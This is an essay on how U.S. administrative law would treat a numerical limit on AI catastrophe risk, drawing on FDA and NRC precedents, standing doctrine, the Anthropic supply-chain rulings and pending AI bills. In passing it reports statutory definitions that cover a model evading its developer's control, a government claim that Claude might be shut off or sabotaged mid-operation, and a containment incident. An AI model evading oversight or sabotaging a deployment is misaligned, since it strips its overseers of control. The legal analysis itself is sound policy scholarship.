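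A numerical limit is hard to defend as an interpretation of a general standard. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a dealer in lions and tigers had a six-foot fence around his property. A regulation required sturdy enclosures, and an internal memo interpreted this to mean a fence at least eight feet high. Richard Posner wrote for the Seventh Circuit that no one could derive exactly eight feet from "sturdy" by interpretation. The choice might be sensible, but the department had to take public comments before making it binding. Commerce likewise could not derive 1 in 100,000 from "unreasonable risk" by interpretation, so it would have to present the figure as a policy.

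### Twenty parts per billion

The closest case on an acceptable level of risk concerns aflatoxins, which molds produce on corn and which cause cancer in laboratory animals. According to FDA's *Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Feeds*, the agency set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion in 1969, based on what it could measure and its aim of keeping exposure as low as possible. It never took comments on the level. A group of organizations and private citizens sued.

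The FDA argued that its action levels merely described its enforcement policy. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit disagreed, citing the FDA's own words and conduct. FDA regulations defined an action level as the point at which food "will be deemed to be adulterated". The agency expected producers who exceeded the level to get an exemption, which they would not need if the level were only advice. It had also warned South Carolina's agriculture department that corn above 20 ppb would be subject to condemnation if shipped outside an approved plan.

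The FDA argued that if it took a producer to court, it would still have to prove that the corn was adulterated, and that exceeding 20 ppb would not be enough proof. The judges agreed that this counted in the agency's favor, but thought that the FDA had bound itself. Its lawyer had conceded that it would be very hard to justify prosecuting someone whose corn was below 20 ppb.

Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point. He would have applied only the Pacific Gas test, under which the action level had no legal force because the FDA still had to prove its case with scientific evidence. His approach is clearer, and it doesn't penalize an agency for telling companies what to expect. But the majority probably described the level's real effect better, because few farmers would risk a harvest to find out whether the FDA could prove its case.

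The court said the FDA could keep using action levels if they were pure policy statements, and the agency's *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000) still included aflatoxin. After new feeding studies, the FDA also accepted more than 20 ppb in feed for some animals, a kind of revision that is easy to make through guidance.

### The nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its numerical risk goals much less closely to individual decisions. Congress never defined the "adequate protection" that a reactor must provide. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency had no method for calculating reactor risk until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals. In 1980 the committee proposed pairs of numbers, each with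 an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. The proposal gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once.

The NRC's 1986 policy statement was simpler. It set two objectives:

- The average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- The population near a plant should face a risk of fatal cancer from its operation no greater than 0.1% of the total cancer risk from all other causes.

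If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first objective allows a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. If about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the second allows 2 in a million. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, because engineers can estimate releases more easily than deaths. Its staff then had great difficulty defining a "large release". An AI agency that replaced deaths with "serious loss of control" would probably have the same difficulty defining that term.

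The NRC decided in 1990 that adequate protection is a "case by case finding" about a particular plant and site, while its safety goals apply to reactors in general. Meeting the goals does not excuse a plant from any regulation, and the NRC does not use them to make specific licensing decisions, partly because the risk estimates are so uncertain. It therefore avoided the FDA's mistake of using numbers to decide individual cases. The NRC presumes that a plant that follows the regulations is adequately safe, and uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. According to an NRC staff paper, the goals have also influenced its analysis of whether to impose new requirements on existing plants.

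Unlike a bare number, the 0.1% formula ties the new risk to risks people already bear, which makes it appealing. But it measures the risk to each person. If every American counted as living near the plant, the first objective would allow about a 1 in 5,900 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that killed a million people, which is 17 times the example rule's limit.

### A policy that Congress revoked

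Another NRC policy statement failed within two years. In 1990 the agency announced that some radiation exposures were "below regulatory concern". It would consider exempting a practice from its controls if nobody would receive more than 10 millirem a year from it, or 1 millirem if the practice was widespread. The agency estimated that 10 millirem gave a person about a 5 in a million chance of fatal cancer.

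The statement exempted nothing by itself, since each exemption would have needed a separate decision. But states and citizens' groups expected radioactive waste to end up in ordinary landfills and recycled goods, and the NRC suspended the policy in 1991. Congress revoked it the next year in the Energy Policy Act, along with a related statement from 1986.

The 1990 policy's figure of 5 in a million is only two and a half times the cancer objective in the safety goals, which have lasted for 40 years. That gap hardly explains why the two were received so differently. The goals described how safe regulated plants should be, while the 1990 policy identified exposures the government might stop controlling. People could easily read a published AI tolerance the way they read the 1990 policy. Many would think the government had approved a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths, even if the document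 permitted nothing new.

### The goals in the new reactor rule

The NRC recently declined to make the safety goals binding. In 2019, Congress told it to write a licensing rule for new kinds of reactors, and the NRC staff's draft used the 0.1% objectives as one of several performance standards. The commissioners removed them and said applicants would instead propose their own measure of a plant's total risk, with no single requirement determining whether a plant was "safe enough" (Safford 2024, *Staff Requirements*).

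Commissioner Caputo gave two legal reasons in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, arguing that the agency had always meant the goals to apply generically and that the APA requires it to consider cost except when a measure is necessary for adequate protection. The second argument seems too broad, because *Michigan v. EPA* rested on the meaning of the word "appropriate" in one statute. An AI developer could still make the same argument. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* objected on practical grounds that the health effects in question are too small to measure while a plant is running.

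The final rule took effect on April 29, 2026, as an optional alternative to the older licensing rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires risk objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC but gives no number. One public commenter had asked for a number, while another complained that the rule was indirectly bringing back the 0.1% objectives. The NRC (2026) replied that the objectives were one acceptable approach and that applicants could propose others. In August the agency published its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which describes approaches its staff would accept, and took comments until September 21.

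This is the nearest existing model for approving an AI developer's own risk tolerance. A binding rule requires the company to set a tolerance, and guidance describes which tolerances are likely to be approved. The arrangement will stay lawful only if NRC staff seriously consider the alternatives that companies propose. If staff reject every alternative to the 0.1% objectives, an applicant could argue that the guide works like the FDA's action levels. Commerce could not simply copy the arrangement, because it lacks a licensing statute comparable to the NRC's.

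### A suggested tolerance for AI

It would very likely be lawful for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to recommend without notice and comment that developers not release a model with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million Americans. CAISI has no power to punish developers, so they would not break the law by ignoring the recommendation. CAISI should still avoid announcing that riskier models "will be deemed unsafe" or offering exemptions, since the FDA lost in court partly because it used similar language and offered exemptions.

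The figure could still influence the whole industry, even though CAISI would not have answered any public comments on it. A federal purchasing officer might write it into a contract, or an injured person's lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. An insurer might charge more to cover a company that exceeded it.

If Congress let Commerce license frontier models and refuse any that posed an "unreasonable risk", and Commerce's staff rejected every application above CAISI's recommended figure, the recommendation would have become a rule. Commerce would be treating it as controlling, as the EPA did with its guidance in *Appalachian Power*, and under *Hoctor*, Commerce could not call it an interpretation. A promise never to refuse a model below the figure could also make it a rule, because the FDA bound itself partly by reassuring producers.

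Commerce could take public comments and adopt the figure as a rule, or it could keep the figure as a starting point and decide each application on its evidence. Under the second option, officials would have to be willing in practice to depart from the figure. If Commerce had licensed a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 because the estimate was deliberately cautious, and refused one at 1 in 200,000 because its tests were poor, a judge could see that officials were using their judgment. Decisions like these would help Commerce much more than a disclaimer saying that the figure is not binding.

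### The unpublished framework

The 2026 framework, under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models, is harder to classify because the public cannot read it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the executive order behind the framework invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory permit system with so little legal support. If developers are free in practice to decline, the framework is not a legislative rule.

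The best evidence that developers are not free to refuse is what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. A developer could argue under *Appalachian Power* that the government has led companies to expect retaliation if they refuse. The government could reply, citing *National Mining*, that the framework imposes no penalty and that any export control would rest on a separate law that Commerce could use anyway. I think the developer's account is closer to how companies now behave, but a court would have trouble tying the threat to the framework without seeing its text. The framework's terms could settle the matter. Conner pointed out in October that nobody outside knew whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would look much more like an obligation than advice.

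Companies may have reasons besides pressure to take part. Just Security argues that leading developers gain from a system in which they help write the rules and become, or choose, the "trusted partners" who get new models first. Smaller rivals have no such role. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, access to a new model before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily check.

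### Secrecy and the duty to publish

The APA requires agencies to publish both their binding rules and their general policies in the Federal Register, even when a policy is exempt from public comment. If an agency does not publish a policy, it may not use that policy against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of it.

That protection would do little for the companies in the framework, which have presumably seen the terms, but it could help an outsider, such as a startup penalized by the government under criteria the startup had never seen. Properly classified material is exempt from publication, and this exemption probably covers the National Security Agency's hacking tests. The exemption is a much weaker justification for withholding unclassified terms that officials have already shared with several companies.

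### When an agency may skip public comment on a binding rule

The APA's rulemaking procedures do not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Courts read this exemption narrowly. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the military exemption to Energy Department rules for civilian guards at a nuclear weapons site, because the guards were not performing a military function. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington struck down limits on asylum because, although the limits concerned people crossing the border, they did not "clearly and directly" involve foreign affairs.

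The State Department takes a much broader view. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Courts do not have to agree. For export controls the declaration adds little, because the export statute already exempts Commerce from these procedures. The declaration would not cover the example rule, which governs domestic sales.

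The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the APA's rulemaking section but requires at least 30 days of public comment. An official may postpone the comment period for a temporary rule in "urgent and compelling circumstances". If Commerce based the example rule on that Act, it would have to take comments even if a judge accepted that AI safety was a military function.

Under other statutes, an agency can skip public comment for "good cause". The D.C. Circuit allowed this in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) for rules that let the government revoke the licenses of foreign pilots it considered security threats. Commerce could make a similar case for a short emergency order after discovering a dangerous flaw in a model. It would have trouble justifying a permanent yearly limit on risk this way, because a danger expected to last for decades leaves time for public comment.

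### White House policy on guidance

Since 2007, the White House budget office has told agencies to avoid words such as "must" in significant guidance unless they are describing an existing legal duty. It has also told them to take comments on guidance with large economic effects. In 2019, President Trump also ordered agencies to post their guidance online and make clear that it was not binding. President Biden revoked that order in 2021. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi restored a ban on Justice Department guidance that creates new obligations for the public.

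A secret framework that companies feel obliged to follow fits poorly with those policies. But a developer could not sue to enforce the policies, and the 2007 instructions make exceptions for military and foreign affairs matters.

### Speed against staying power

Speed is the best argument for guidance on AI. CAISI could recommend a tolerance this month and revise it when a new model or a better method of estimating risk appeared. A legislative rule might take a year or more, and estimates of AI risk are so poor that Commerce might well want to change its number before the rule took effect. Commerce could also learn from an early recommendation which figures developers can estimate.

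Guidance has the least effect on the developers who matter most, because a reckless company could lawfully ignore a limit that a careful one would probably have stayed below anyway. If an agency uses informal threats to make companies comply, it gets some of a rule's effect without having to explain how it chose the limit or answer objections to it. The threats also make the guidance look more like an unlawful rule.

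The next administration could withdraw a recommended tolerance in a day. Repealing a legislative rule normally requires another round of comment and a reasoned explanation, although President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to use the good cause exception to repeal rules they consider unlawful. The NRC's safety goals show that a policy statement can still last for decades if an agency builds its other work around it. The NRC also had a licensing statute, binding regulations and years of risk studies, none of which an AI agency would have if it published only a number.

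## How the limit would be challenged in court

Courts enforce the limits on agencies only when someone sues, and they won't hear a case from a person who merely believes that an agency has broken the law. If Commerce adopted the example rule, the developers it restricted could sue almost at once. People who thought the rule allowed too much risk would find it much harder to get into court.

### Who has standing

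Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff has standing to sue only if the agency caused its injury and a court order would probably remedy it. A developer that cannot sell a finished model because of the limit easily qualifies. Since *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), a company has generally been able to challenge a rule without breaking it first or waiting for the agency to enforce it, if obeying would be expensive and disobeying would risk serious penalties.

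A business that builds its product on somebody else's model also has a reasonable claim to standing. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of California rules that made carmakers sell more electric vehicles. The rules did not regulate the fuel producers, but the Supreme Court let them sue because electric cars obviously reduce gasoline sales. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) describes the decision as making it easier for businesses to challenge the regulation of others.

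The right to sue can also last for decades. A plaintiff normally has six years to challenge a federal rule, but the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) that the six years begin when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. An AI company founded in 2035 could likewise challenge a limit that Commerce adopted in 2027.

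A citizen who thinks the limit is too lax has to claim a small chance of future harm as an injury. The most helpful precedent is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The D.C. Circuit accepted a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 as an injury, partly because at that rate two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer. At the example rule's limit, a single model would expose each American to a risk of about 1 in 490,000 over 70 years, less than half the risk in that case. Twenty such models would bring the risk to about 1 in 24,000.

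Later cases make standing harder to establish. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit said that a plaintiff who relies on increased risk must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer an injury from the statistical likelihood that some of a group's many members would suffer one. The citizen would also have trouble showing that a win would help, because striking down a lax limit would leave developers with no limit until Commerce wrote another. A rival developer that Commerce had held to a stricter tolerance would probably be a better plaintiff, since it could point to lost sales.

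### When a decision is final

The APA generally lets courts review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The example rule would be final when Commerce published it. A draft of the rule would not be final, nor would a CAISI memo reporting a model's worrying score on a biology test.

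A formal finding that a model exceeded the limit would probably be final even before Commerce imposed a penalty. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps told a peat-mining company that its land contained federally protected waters. The company could then apply for an expensive permit, or dig without one and risk fines of up to $37,500 a day. All eight justices allowed it to sue without first doing either. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years, so the Corps' decision had legal consequences whichever way it came out.

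An informal announcement can also be final. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the post as final because a cabinet secretary had stated a settled position and demanded immediate compliance. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no authority to order it. Judge Rita Lin answered that, under that reasoning, agencies could escape review by exceeding their powers.

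Lin was stricter about other agencies' actions. President Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Energy Department, had issued orders to do so, and she considered those orders final. The Commerce Department and four others had taken steps to comply, but the claims against them failed because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

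### The developer that never sues

A developer that delays a model at officials' request may have a claim that the request was really an order. But it has good reasons not to sue, since it may want government contracts, early warning of new rules, or a quick answer about its next release. Anthropic went to court within a week of the supply-chain designation, but it seems to have dealt with the June export letter by negotiating. Customers had both models back in under three weeks. The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to decide Anthropic's supply-chain case, even on an expedited schedule, and newer models may overtake a frontier model in that time.

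If the developer doesn't sue, its customers may not be able to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and the users could not trace particular removals to the government. A company waiting for GPT-5.6 in June would have faced the same difficulty, because OpenAI could say it had chosen a cautious launch. Legion's position was stronger because Commerce had sent Anthropic a written order.

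A judge might therefore never rule on an arrangement like the 2026 framework, even if it violates several of the doctrines that limit agencies. Protect Democracy could sue to obtain the framework's text because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone whose records request is refused challenge the refusal, but that right does not extend to challenging the framework itself.

### What export law keeps out of court

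The Export Control Reform Act removes most of the usual grounds for a lawsuit. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review do not apply to functions that Commerce exercises under the Act. A developer therefore cannot sue under those sections on the grounds that an export order is arbitrary or that Commerce skipped public comment. The end of Chevron deference may also help developers less here, because the Supreme Court based that ruling on one of the sections that do not apply.

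Courts can hear constitutional claims even when a statute bars review, unless Congress has clearly excluded those claims too. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred review of his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about a letter that gave it roughly 90 minutes to comply. A court that agreed might only have ordered Commerce to explain itself and decide again.

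A developer can also argue that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. These claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese manufacturer argued that export law did not let Commerce blacklist it over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit said the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit on its authority, which is much harder than showing that it had misread the law. Lin also rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim against the President's directive, though she ruled for the company on most of its other claims.

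The argument that using a hosted model is not a "release" would probably fail under this standard, though it might well win in an ordinary case. Commerce's reading is doubtful, but no provision plainly forbids it. A developer could disobey the order and raise the argument as a defense, but willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

The example rule would not get this protection if Commerce issued it under the Defense Production Act, which leaves the APA's judicial review provisions in place.

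### How judges review a prediction

The usual test for arbitrary decisions comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. They dropped the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to install automatic belts that passengers could easily detach, and the regulators doubted that such belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not considered requiring airbags alone.

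Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches an implausible conclusion. The Court also held that an agency cannot justify a decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty" and must explain why the available evidence still supports its choice. The same test would apply if a later administration repealed the example rule on the ground that nobody can measure AI risk.

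Courts defer more when an agency must predict something that science cannot yet settle. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. The Commission could not test this because no permanent repository existed. The Court said that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" toward predictions of this kind. It noted that the Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly, made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis, and used the figure for a limited purpose.

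The Supreme Court took a similar attitude in *Seven County* in 2025. An appeals court had faulted regulators for approving an 88-mile railway in Utah without fully studying the oil drilling and refining it might encourage. The Court reversed, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". But the environmental law in that case only required the agency to study effects, not to avoid them, so a judge might look harder at a rule that kept a product off the market.

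Courts do not always defer to agencies, even on technical questions. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the EPA used a standard laboratory test to predict how much poison would leak from treated smelter waste. Measurements at a landfill showed the test was badly wrong for this waste, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the treatment standard that depended on it. Developers would cite this case against AI evaluations. If a model scored highly on a virology test but a careful trial found it barely helped novices in a real laboratory, Commerce could not keep relying on the test without explaining the difference.

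### Two courts on Anthropic

The litigation over Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how much these principles depend on the judge when the government invokes national security. Hegseth made the designation under two statutes because Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of its Claude models. Challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

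The case before Lin involved section 3252 of the military procurement code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The section also bars court review in some cases where the government limits disclosure of its decision, though Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. The government filed its whole record publicly, and Lin decided the case on August 27.

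Lin found the designation arbitrary as well as unauthorized. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo that an official prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The same official was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the day after the designation became final, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. He later told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week after that, he no longer made this claim and warned about corrupted updates instead. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security, but found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

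The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, by two votes to one. The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a system, and Katsas read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. He found ample support for the designation because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute covered only deceptive, hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the majority's reading could turn an ordinary contract restriction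 into a security risk.

The difference in wording could explain why the two courts disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government. In the passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied instead on the timeline. The department had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and acted only when the contract talks collapsed.

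The D.C. Circuit accepted the department's uncertainty about Claude's behavior as support for the designation, but Lin gave such doubts little weight, partly because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her view is more persuasive as a reason not to single out one company. A rule for all frontier models would avoid that objection, and Commerce could reasonably cite the difficulty of predicting the models' behavior as one reason for caution.

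Neither ruling applies easily to the example rule, because both courts were reviewing a dispute with a supplier. Even Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but Commerce would need stronger reasons to stop a company from selling to everyone else. The D.C. Circuit's decision may not stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

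### What the record would need

Suppose Commerce blocked a model because it estimated the yearly chance of a million deaths at 1 in 20,000, using test results and the judgments of 15 experts. The developer's own estimate is 1 in 500,000. A judge would not try to decide who was right, but would check whether Commerce had a sensible route from its evidence to its number. The record should contain:

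- The full test results, the conditions of each test, and the evidence that performance on it predicts real harm.
- How Commerce chose the experts, what it asked them, what each one answered, and any financial ties they had to developers.
- The method for combining the answers, which Commerce should choose before seeing them, and the results that other reasonable methods would give.
- The range of uncertainty, and an explanation of where Commerce made cautious assumptions.
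- A reply to the developer's estimate and to other serious criticism.
- The reasons why stronger safeguards or a limited release would not be enough.
- An explanation of why similar models remain on sale.

Commerce would have to assemble all this before deciding, because courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. The hardest problem would be a range of estimates that included the legal limit, because the outcome would then depend on which estimate Commerce used. The rule should therefore specify in advance whether the mean, the median or a cautious upper estimate counts. Otherwise officials could pick whichever gave the answer they wanted.

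A developer that won its case might not be able to release its model immediately. Courts usually cancel an unlawful action, as Lin did, but they sometimes leave it in force while the agency corrects its mistakes. They weigh how serious the errors are against the disruption that cancellation would cause. If Commerce had good evidence of danger but had explained its number badly, a judge would have a strong reason to leave the limit in place. The reason would be even stronger if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, since nobody could recall them afterward.

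### Suing over too little protection

A safety group with standing could challenge the example rule as too weak, but courts would give a lax limit the same deference as a strict one. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court deferred to the agency and the environmentalists lost. The group's best argument would be a gap in the reasoning, such as Commerce's failure to consider the combined risk from 20 models.

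An agency that has done nothing is harder to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out executions with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because the agency has to choose how to use its limited resources. If Commerce knew that a developer had broken the example rule and took no action, an outsider probably could not get a court to intervene.

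In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the government protect public land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a judge can compel an agency to act only if the law requires a specific, discrete action. No statute requires Commerce to limit the risk from frontier models, so a suit demanding a limit would fail.

A group could instead petition Commerce for a rule and challenge a refusal in court. This worked in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court found that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastline, even though many others shared the harm. It also rejected the EPA's policy reasons for waiting, such as a preference for voluntary programs, because the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate if it judged that the gases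 endangered the public. The EPA had to make that judgment or explain, in terms of the statute, why it could not.

Because the Defense Production Act only sets out what the President "may" do, Commerce could refuse a petition on the ground that it preferred voluntary testing, a reason close to the one the Court rejected in *Massachusetts*. A state might also have more trouble establishing standing today. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, and it warned lower courts to be careful with claims based on a federal policy's indirect costs to a state.

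## What an authorizing statute would need to say

Congress could remove most of the legal obstacles to the example rule with a one-page statute. It would have to decide how much to settle in the statute, because wording that protects a rule in court usually makes the rule harder to change.

Legislators have several recent texts to work from. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In July 2026, six House members led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of a broader draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). California has already enacted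 SB 53.

None of the federal texts is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and could pass an AI bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

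### Defining the catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. The legislature specified how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so "material" could mean a 1 in 100 chance or a 1 in 100,000 chance.

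That gap does little harm in California, where the state never has to decide whether a developer's remaining risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act copies the definition almost word for word but also lets the Commerce Department suspend a model. A developer facing suspension would have good reason to argue that its risk was not material, and since the end of Chevron deference, a judge would decide what "material" means.

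A precise definition of harm helps against a nondelegation challenge because it gives the agency a limit that a court can enforce. It also helps against a major questions challenge because it shows that Congress meant the agency to deal with this danger. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines harm much more loosely. Its "adverse AI incidents" include a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, and its "loss-of-control scenario" covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would technically include a chatbot that ignored a request for a shorter answer. Such broad definitions are tolerable in a bill about collecting data, but they would be a poor basis for a ban.

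Legislators who write a precise statute may leave something out. A model that helped with a hundred separate attacks, each killing 40 people, might never cause a "single incident" large enough to count. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, a month after the Act was introduced, one of its sponsors already wanted to add language on containing models, following an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

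The definition of catastrophe also determines which probability limit makes sense. If Congress combined the example rule's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year with SB 53's 50-person threshold, a model at the limit could account for as little as one expected casualty every 2,000 years. Few developers could show that they met such a limit, and an ordinary factory probably could not either.

### Who decides, and who can fire them

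Congress could give the decision to a department, as both bills do, or to an independent commission whose members the President can remove only for misconduct or neglect. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it risky to rely on that protection from removal, though a commission sounds attractive after a year in which officials were accused of using AI controls to punish a company they disliked.

President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without citing any of the reasons the statute requires. The government asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the commissioners' protection from being fired without such a reason. The Court let the firing take effect while it considered the case, and at the argument in December 2025 most of the conservative justices seemed sympathetic to the President. Protection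 for an agency's single director was already doubtful, because the Court had held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being fired without cause.

On the government's view, Congress could still create an AI commission with several members and fixed terms, but the President could replace them whenever they set a limit he disliked. A developer could also sue over any removal protection. It would probably win little, since in *Seila Law* the Court struck down the protection and left the agency's powers intact, but the case could take years.

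Naming the Commerce Secretary avoids both this problem and Justice Kavanaugh's objection to broad delegations to independent agencies, but it allows more political control. Congress would then have to restrain the Secretary through the statute's other terms, by setting the limit itself or by requiring written findings that a court can check. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by requiring an emergency order to state its factual basis, the criteria for lifting it, and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

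### A number, a phrase or a duty to choose

Setting the number in the statute is the strongest answer to a nondelegation challenge, because Congress would have made the central choice. Commerce also would not have to explain why it picked 1 in 100,000. But only Congress could change the figure, and the FDA's experience with the Delaney Clause shows how long an agency can have to apply a rule it considers unscientific.

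A verbal standard is easier to adapt. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining acceptable risk, since it requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the Act, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This test addresses how to weigh lives against money, a question that Rehnquist, in the Benzene case, thought Congress had avoided. It also makes clear that cost is relevant, so nobody would need to litigate what a word like "appropriate" implies, as the parties did in *Michigan v. EPA*.

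However, the standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would bring the public $20 billion in benefits a year. At $13 million per statistical life, a 1 in 650 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected cost of about $20 billion, so any lower risk would pass. A 1 in 650 chance is roughly 150 times the example rule's limit, and the permitted risk would rise in proportion to the model's benefits. If Congress doesn't want that result, it could set a maximum risk that no benefit can justify and let the agency weigh benefits against risks below that maximum.

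Under the third option, the statute would say that the Secretary "shall" choose a limit by a certain date, consider listed factors, and review the limit regularly. A court can enforce a specific duty like this if the agency does nothing, but it could not if the statute only said "may". The agency could also revise the limit in response to new evidence, though each revision would bring another round of comments and probably another lawsuit.

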